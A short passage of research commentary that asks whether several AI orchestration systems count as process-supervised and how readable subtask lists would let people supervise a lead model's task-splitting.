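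Most of these systems are not process-supervised in either sense. Ought's sense requires someone to judge each part by how well it does its own job, including the part that splits the task. *E³-Orch* and *COLLATOR* reward the final result, the cost and the form of the plan. *AOrchestra* comes closest, since copying an expert's delegation decisions supervises the split directly. But it also offers a second method, in which another model rewrites the lead model's instructions based on task performance and cost, which is outcome feedback. As the papers describe them, none of these rewards grades the lines of reasoning the lead model writes, so the systems don't fit the other sense either.

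Splitting a task leaves a list of subtasks and results that a person can read. In *E³-Orch*, the models that do the subtasks don't change during training, so training can't teach a model asked for dropouts to return something else. The lead model's choice of subtasks can still drift. To supervise that choice, a developer would have to pay people to grade lists of subtasks as well as final answers.
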